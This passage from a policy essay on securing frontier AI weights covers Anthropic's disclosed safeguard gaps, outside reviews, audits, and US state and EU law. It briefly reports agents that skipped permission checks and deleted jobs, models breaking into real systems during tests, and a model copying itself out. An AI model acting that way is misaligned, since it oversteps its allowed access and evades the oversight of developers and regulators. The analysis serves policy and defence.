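The company is unusually candid about who could succeed in stealing the weights, but the summary is still its own description of its controls. The summary mentions no exercise in which a team with a criminal group's resources tried to steal them. Readers can use it to look for missing controls, but not to verify that the listed ones work.

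The value of the weights has also increased. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has an internal model apparently more powerful than its Mythos models. On an internal test of diagnosing the causes of past problems at Anthropic, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent. Thezvi argues that a theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad and that ASL-3 protection, which doesn't cover attacks by states, is no longer good enough. Better evidence about the existing controls wouldn't answer that criticism, because he objects to the level of protection they are meant to provide.

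### 133 million exchanges without filters

The most serious failure that Anthropic disclosed in August was a gap in a deployment safeguard. Between May 2025 and April 2026, contractors on its human feedback platforms generated around 133 million exchanges without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Most of these contractors could hold open-ended conversations.

According to The Next Web, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people sent in that period, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that could have both harmful and legitimate uses.

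Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short and a weapons project would need help over weeks. That is reasonable, but the review can't fully confirm it, because a search by one model may miss carefully worded questions and staff apparently did not go through the 757 transcripts from colleagues.

In February 2026, while the gap was open, Anthropic listed real-time classifiers among its protections and rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". Anthropic now says its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it has raised the earlier rating to low. The formal process of expert drafting, internal criticism and approval by two executives hadn't caught the error.

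Anthropic had switched off working classifiers on platforms that its risk assessment then overlooked. This failure doesn't show that anyone could have copied the weights, because different systems protect them. The equivalent failure for weight security would be a forgotten copy of the weights outside a working approval system.

The contractor case should nevertheless lower confidence in controls that no outsider has tested. If a reader had given each of Anthropic's ten weight controls an independent 5 per cent chance of a serious unnoticed gap, the chance of at least one such gap would be 40 per cent. Doubling each estimate in light of the contractor case would raise that chance to 65 per cent. These figures are invented, but Anthropic itself now considers it more likely that similar problems remain undiscovered.

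Controls that fail open, allowing what they should block, are particularly hard to notice. Engineers complain within minutes if an approval system wrongly blocks everyone, but they have no reason to complain if it lets everyone through. Companies can catch these failures by regularly attempting forbidden actions. A program could ask a harmless test question on every platform each day and raise an alarm if the classifier didn't block it. This test might have ended the contractor gap in a day instead of eleven months. A similar program could try to read weights without approval.

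In the same report, Anthropic disclosed other failures that had gone unnoticed. Filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of training data had not worked for several model generations, according to thezvi. Separately, an employee whose AI use wasn't monitored started an agent on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, and that agent created others that skipped permission checks. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic found out only because one of the agents deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm it.

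Thezvi praises Anthropic for revealing a lot that it didn't have to. But the contractor gap probably fell under Anthropic's own rule on departures from described safeguards, although the company decides which departures are noteworthy. Anthropic says it publishes such failures partly so that other developers look for the same gaps. A company that discloses no failures may not have looked for them, so Anthropic's disclosures are poor evidence that its controls are worse than its rivals'.

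### What METR's review of the February report achieved

Outside reviewers can check whether a company's evidence supports its claims, as METR has done. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR's reviewers read that argument along with non-public material from Anthropic, and concluded in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Their criticism concerns the argument, so the risk may still have been very low.

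METR (2026) published two versions of the review on 8 May. One assesses the section as Anthropic first supplied it, and the other takes account of changes that METR expected in the public text. METR listed the differences between them and recommended the original to readers. The criticism also appears in the updated version, so the expected changes had not resolved it. A certificate, by contrast, seldom shows what the company changed before it passed.

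The review also had limits. It appeared more than two months after the report, when Anthropic had already announced the more capable Mythos Preview. METR's later review of the same subject in the August report took nearly three months.

Neither review is evidence that the weights are safe, because METR was examining automated research, not security. A security reviewer with the same freedom as METR could read the six hidden caveats, compare the access logs with the approvals, watch a simulated theft, and say publicly whether the evidence supports Anthropic's claims. Anthropic does not appear to have published such a review.

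Anthropic has tried part of the arrangement, though. For its pilot risk report, it gave METR and an internal stress-testing team all the redacted text and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). Readers at least knew that someone outside the company had seen the text withheld from them.

### How much can a company disclose?

Details about security can help attackers. A thief who knows that the bandwidth limit is ten megabits per second can calculate that a one-terabyte model, compressed to 250 gigabytes, will take 2.3 days to copy, and wait for a long weekend. A list of exempt laptops would show him which employees to target. AI models learning these details is now a concern too. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic withheld details of specific weaknesses in its internal monitoring partly to keep them out of training data.

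Secrecy matters more for some controls than for others. A hardware key remains strong even when everyone knows how it works, but a decoy file is useless once a thief knows its name. Companies can therefore describe their login systems fully while saying little about decoys. They can also safely disclose most gaps after closing them, as Anthropic did with the contractor platforms.

Too much secrecy leaves even legislators relying on what the company tells them. After Anthropic's models broke into real systems during tests, members of Congress asked the company for information, and it did not provide some of what they wanted. In a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, they called this unwillingness "deeply concerning" and asked whether Anthropic would publish a complete timeline and METR's full findings. They also noted that the earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months,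 and that Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Full publication might expose unfixed weaknesses, but the legislators can't tell from a refusal whether it would.

A confidential audit could reduce the conflict. The auditor would inspect the evidence on the company's premises, take no copies, and run or observe an attack. Afterwards the auditor would publish a short statement in a fixed form:

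- the attacker the exercise imitated, with its budget, duration and starting access;
- the share of sites and copies of the weights that it covered;
- whether the team reached its target, published after repairs if it did;
- the number of serious findings still open and the age of the oldest.

None of this information helps a thief work out where to start. The public would learn much more from it than from a list of ten controls, and could compare developers if they all used the same form.

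An auditor who knows the open weaknesses of several developers would be an attractive target for bribery or hacking. Auditors would therefore need vetting, and no single person should see everything. They would also have to return to check that the weaknesses they found had been fixed. When METR and Redwood reported on their review of OpenAI's safeguards in October 2026, they had only the company's word that it had fixed the vulnerabilities they found.

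An auditor's statement is weak evidence if the company picks the auditor and can suppress a bad result. Anthropic could apply its existing rules for outside reviewers, which require the Trust to approve the choice and let the reviewer publish disagreements. The public would still have to trust the auditor, but it could check the auditor's record. For example, METR's agreement in November that the risks were low is more credible because in May it had told the same company that its argument was inadequate.

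## Which laws turn the commitments into duties?

Developers can abandon most of the promises in a scaling policy whenever they choose. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The European Union goes further by also setting security goals.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
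|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | As in California | As in California | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Security of weights | Describe the practices that protect unreleased weights | Describe them in detail | As in California | Adequate cybersecurity; under the Code, name the attackers and meet listed aims |
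| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if an incident puts lives in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours | Under the Code, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Outside inspection | None required | None required | Annual audit | The Commission can evaluate models itself |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
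| Start | In force | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |

### California: publish a framework and follow it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025. It requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten subjects, according to the unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). One subject is how they secure "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

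That clause covers theft and tampering by insiders and outsiders, but a developer only has to describe how it "approaches" them. Anthropic, whose ASL-3 standard excludes sophisticated insiders, could comply by describing its controls and disclosing which insiders those controls might not stop.

The act doesn't define "unreleased". The word could refer only to models the company hasn't launched, or to all weights it hasn't published, including those behind products such as ChatGPT. The second reading makes more sense, because a thief can run stolen weights without the developer's filters whether or not the model has launched.

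Large developers must review the framework at least once a year. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. Every three months, or on another schedule they choose, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They may redact published documents to protect their cybersecurity, but they must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

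The duty to report incidents applies to all frontier developers, whatever their revenue. It covers unauthorised access to, or modification or theft of, model weights only if this "results in death or bodily injury". Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, and the act provides them only against large developers, so a smaller developer that fails to report faces no fine under the act.

The act also protects employees responsible for managing the risk of such incidents, a group that should include many security engineers. They may take evidence of a violation, or of a specific and substantial danger to the public, to the Attorney General or a federal authority. The definition of an incident is wider for this purpose and includes weight theft that causes loss of property. This wider definition determines which employees are protected, but does not require the company to report more thefts.

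California had considered stricter rules. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to put cybersecurity protections in place before training, undergo annual outside audits and report incidents within 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. An earlier draft of SB 53 also included annual audits. These would have started only in 2030, to give the new AI auditing profession time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

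### New York and Illinois

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has much the same wording, but it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. Its 72-hour deadline starts when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't gain time by postponing its formal conclusion.

The original version of New York's RAISE Act had stronger protections for model weights. Unauthorised access to weights could itself be a reportable incident, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. An earlier New York State Senate text also required developers to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". The final act contains no such general duty and, like California's law, makes unauthorised access to weights reportable only if it results in death or injury. MultiState's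 *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the negotiators also lowered the fines and left out audits and whistleblower protections.

New York kept a rulemaking power that California's law lacks. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may write rules to carry out the act and consider further reporting requirements, so it could ask for more information about security without a new law.

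Illinois added an audit requirement when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Daily Herald reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

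The auditor sees the unredacted documents, though the developer may require that they be read on its premises and forbid notes. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess whether the senior staff in charge have enough power to do their jobs. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

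Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the act's audit requirement as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. Audits should help most in detecting broken promises. If a company promises in its framework to require two approvals for access to the weights, an auditor can check whether it obtained them. But the act requires auditors to have experience working with experts in the *safety* of frontier models, and does not mention network security or simulated theft. As with other audits, a company could pass with controls that would not stop a skilled thief.

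The three laws have "effectively established a de facto national compliance standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Federal policy could still undo that standard. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that New York's separate standard conflicts with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal law.

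The White House's accord with developers is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but no court can enforce it. But a state could hold a company to the accord's promises if the company copied them into the framework it publishes under that state's law.

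### The EU's security goal

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure. The Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote, explains how to do this. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must find another way to show that they comply with the Act. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories.

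Under the Code, each signatory sets a security goal that names the attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover outside attackers who don't work for a government, insiders, and any others the company expects, given what its models can do now and will soon be able to do. None of the state laws requires a company to name an attacker.

An appendix lists what the defences should achieve. For unreleased weights, signatories should:

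- know where every copy is;
- prevent copying to devices the company doesn't manage;
- encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and protect them during use, with confidential computing where appropriate;
- explicitly authorise the people and software that need access;
- check the backgrounds of people who may obtain it;
- use sandboxes to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out;
- test the defences, including by red teaming.

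A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim. It may also increase protection as a model's capabilities grow. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one already free to download.

The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is the nearest any of these laws comes to a minimum standard. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as "a minimum standard of practice" that may shape expectations worldwide. The minimum should also rise over time, because under the chapter, signatories will often need at least state-of-the-art measures unless they can conclusively rule out the risk with less advanced ones. If one developer shows that its hardware can limit outgoing data at a reasonable cost, others will find it harder to argue that a software setting is enough.

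Anthropic signed the Code, which requires a company's security goal to include insider threats, but its ASL-3 standard covers only basic insiders, who have no access to the weights. The Code doesn't specify how capable the insiders must be, so the Commission would have to decide whether covering basic insiders is enough.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the Code also requires providers to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Providers must give the people responsible appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. A chief information security officer can cite this requirement when other departments refuse to lend the engineers needed to finish a control, though it doesn't give the officer a vote on releases.

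### The Commission's requests since August 2026

The Commission first used its powers over these models within weeks of receiving them, when its AI Office sent formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th.

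One set of requests was about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Mondaq describes its focus as protection against physical, human and AI-related risks, which covers most of a security team's work. The other set was about copyright and training data. More than 30 companies received requests, but accounts differ on how many had to answer the security questions. Mondaq links the figure of more than 30 to the copyright requests, while Arab48 writes that the Commission is reviewing more than 30 replies about safety and security.

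In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that the recipients of the requests included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The requests to the two American companies followed the break-ins by their models that summer. The AI Office had decided that the documents these two companies volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

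A request is not a finding that a company has broken the law, but it must include a warning about possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers don't settle the matter, the Commission can evaluate a model itself, and etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments for this. In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled. Mätzler adds that the AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, so an engineer who thinks her company has misdescribed its defences can tell the regulator directly.

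Bot Mutiny reports that legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to the summer's incidents. One difficulty may be that the Act regulates companies that put models on the EU market, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The answer matters for weight security because a developer's most valuable weights often belong to a model it hasn't released.

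### A contractor copies unreleased weights

Suppose that on a Monday morning in March 2028, a company discovers that a contractor has copied the weights of an unreleased model to his own drive. The company is a large developer that operates in all three states and has signed the EU Code. It doesn't know whether he has shared the copy, and nobody has been harmed.

| Law | If nobody has come to harm | If the theft later causes a death or injury |
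|---|---|---|
| California | No incident report | Report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident |
| New York | No incident report | Report to the new office within 72 hours |
| Illinois | No incident report | Report to the state's emergency agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours |
| EU Code | First report to the AI Office within five days | Further reports as the case develops |

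The Code expressly counts the exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, so the theft alone triggers the five-day reporting deadline given in BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. That deadline expires on Saturday. A company that hasn't signed the Code must still report serious incidents under the Act "without undue delay". But if the Act doesn't cover this unreleased model, the company may have no legal duty to tell any regulator about the theft.

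The states' 24-hour rule doesn't close this gap. It applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but the theft only counts as a critical safety incident once somebody has been hurt. Read literally, the rule doesn't require the company to warn anyone even if it learns that the contractor is about to sell the copy to terrorists. If the contractor injured a guard on his way out, the company might have to file a report, although the danger from the stolen model would be the same.

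Even after an injury, the deadline may never start, because the company can't see how a stolen copy of the model is being used and so may not find out that the model helped cause the injury.

The company can still be liable for the broken control. If it promised in its framework that two people would approve each access, but the contractor needed only one approval, the company has failed to comply with its framework and each of the three states can seek a penalty. In Illinois, the auditor would probably find the failure at the next annual audit. The public might learn about it many months after the theft, and only if the company doesn't redact that part of the report.

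These laws impose no duty on the contractor himself, but prosecutors could charge him with stealing trade secrets, as they did the former Google engineer Linwei Ding. A cloud company also has no duty to report to the states merely because it owns the computer that hosts the model.

A better rule would require developers to tell the state confidentially about any successful copying of frontier weights, even if no one has been hurt. The authorities could then try to recover the copy, or at least prepare for its use. New York's office might be able to add such a requirement under its power to make rules.

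### Will companies promise less?

Any law that punishes a company for breaking its own framework gives it a reason to promise less. If a developer promises two approvals for every read of its model weights, a single read without both breaks the promise, but it is very hard to show that a developer has broken a promise of "appropriate access controls". A cautious lawyer will prefer the vaguer wording, from which readers learn almost nothing about the company's safeguards.

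The American fines give companies only a weak reason to do this. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. If it expects a one in five chance of that fine, the expected cost is $200,000, less than many companies would spend on one senior security engineer. An investigation or a public finding that the company broke its commitments may worry it more. The EU's maximum fine is far higher, and a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could face one of €600 million.

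OpenAI's two documents provide mixed evidence. Only the voluntary one contains the halt clause, which supports the objection. But the legal document is more concrete about protecting weights, probably because California requires a description of these practices.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause about five months after California enacted SB 53. The timing fits the objection too, but Anthropic gave other reasons, mainly that its competitors might not pause. No public evidence shows that the law influenced the decision.

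The laws also make it harder for companies to back away from their commitments. A large developer can't leave weight security out of its framework, and it has to publicly justify any material change to the framework. The words "in detail" in New York's law may allow the state to reject a framework that contains only generalities, although no court has yet decided how much detail the law requires.

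California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. This rule isn't limited to the framework the law requires, so a company can't avoid it by moving a dishonest claim to a voluntary policy or a blog post. The act excuses statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Anthropic could try this defence for its February 2026 Risk Report, which overlooked the missing classifiers on its human feedback platforms.

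The objection is therefore strongest in the American states, where a company largely chooses which of its promises the state will enforce. Vague wording helps a company less in the EU, because the Act requires it to provide adequate security regardless of what it promises in its own framework. But the Commission has not yet shown how strictly it will interpret "adequate". If it accepts almost any security goal, companies will again have an incentive to write weak ones.

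For companies that had published no policy, even a vague framework is an improvement. Once such a company meets the size and revenue thresholds, it must describe how it protects its weights and can face a penalty if the description is false. The laws would make security worse only if the more careful developers reduced their actual protection along with their promises.
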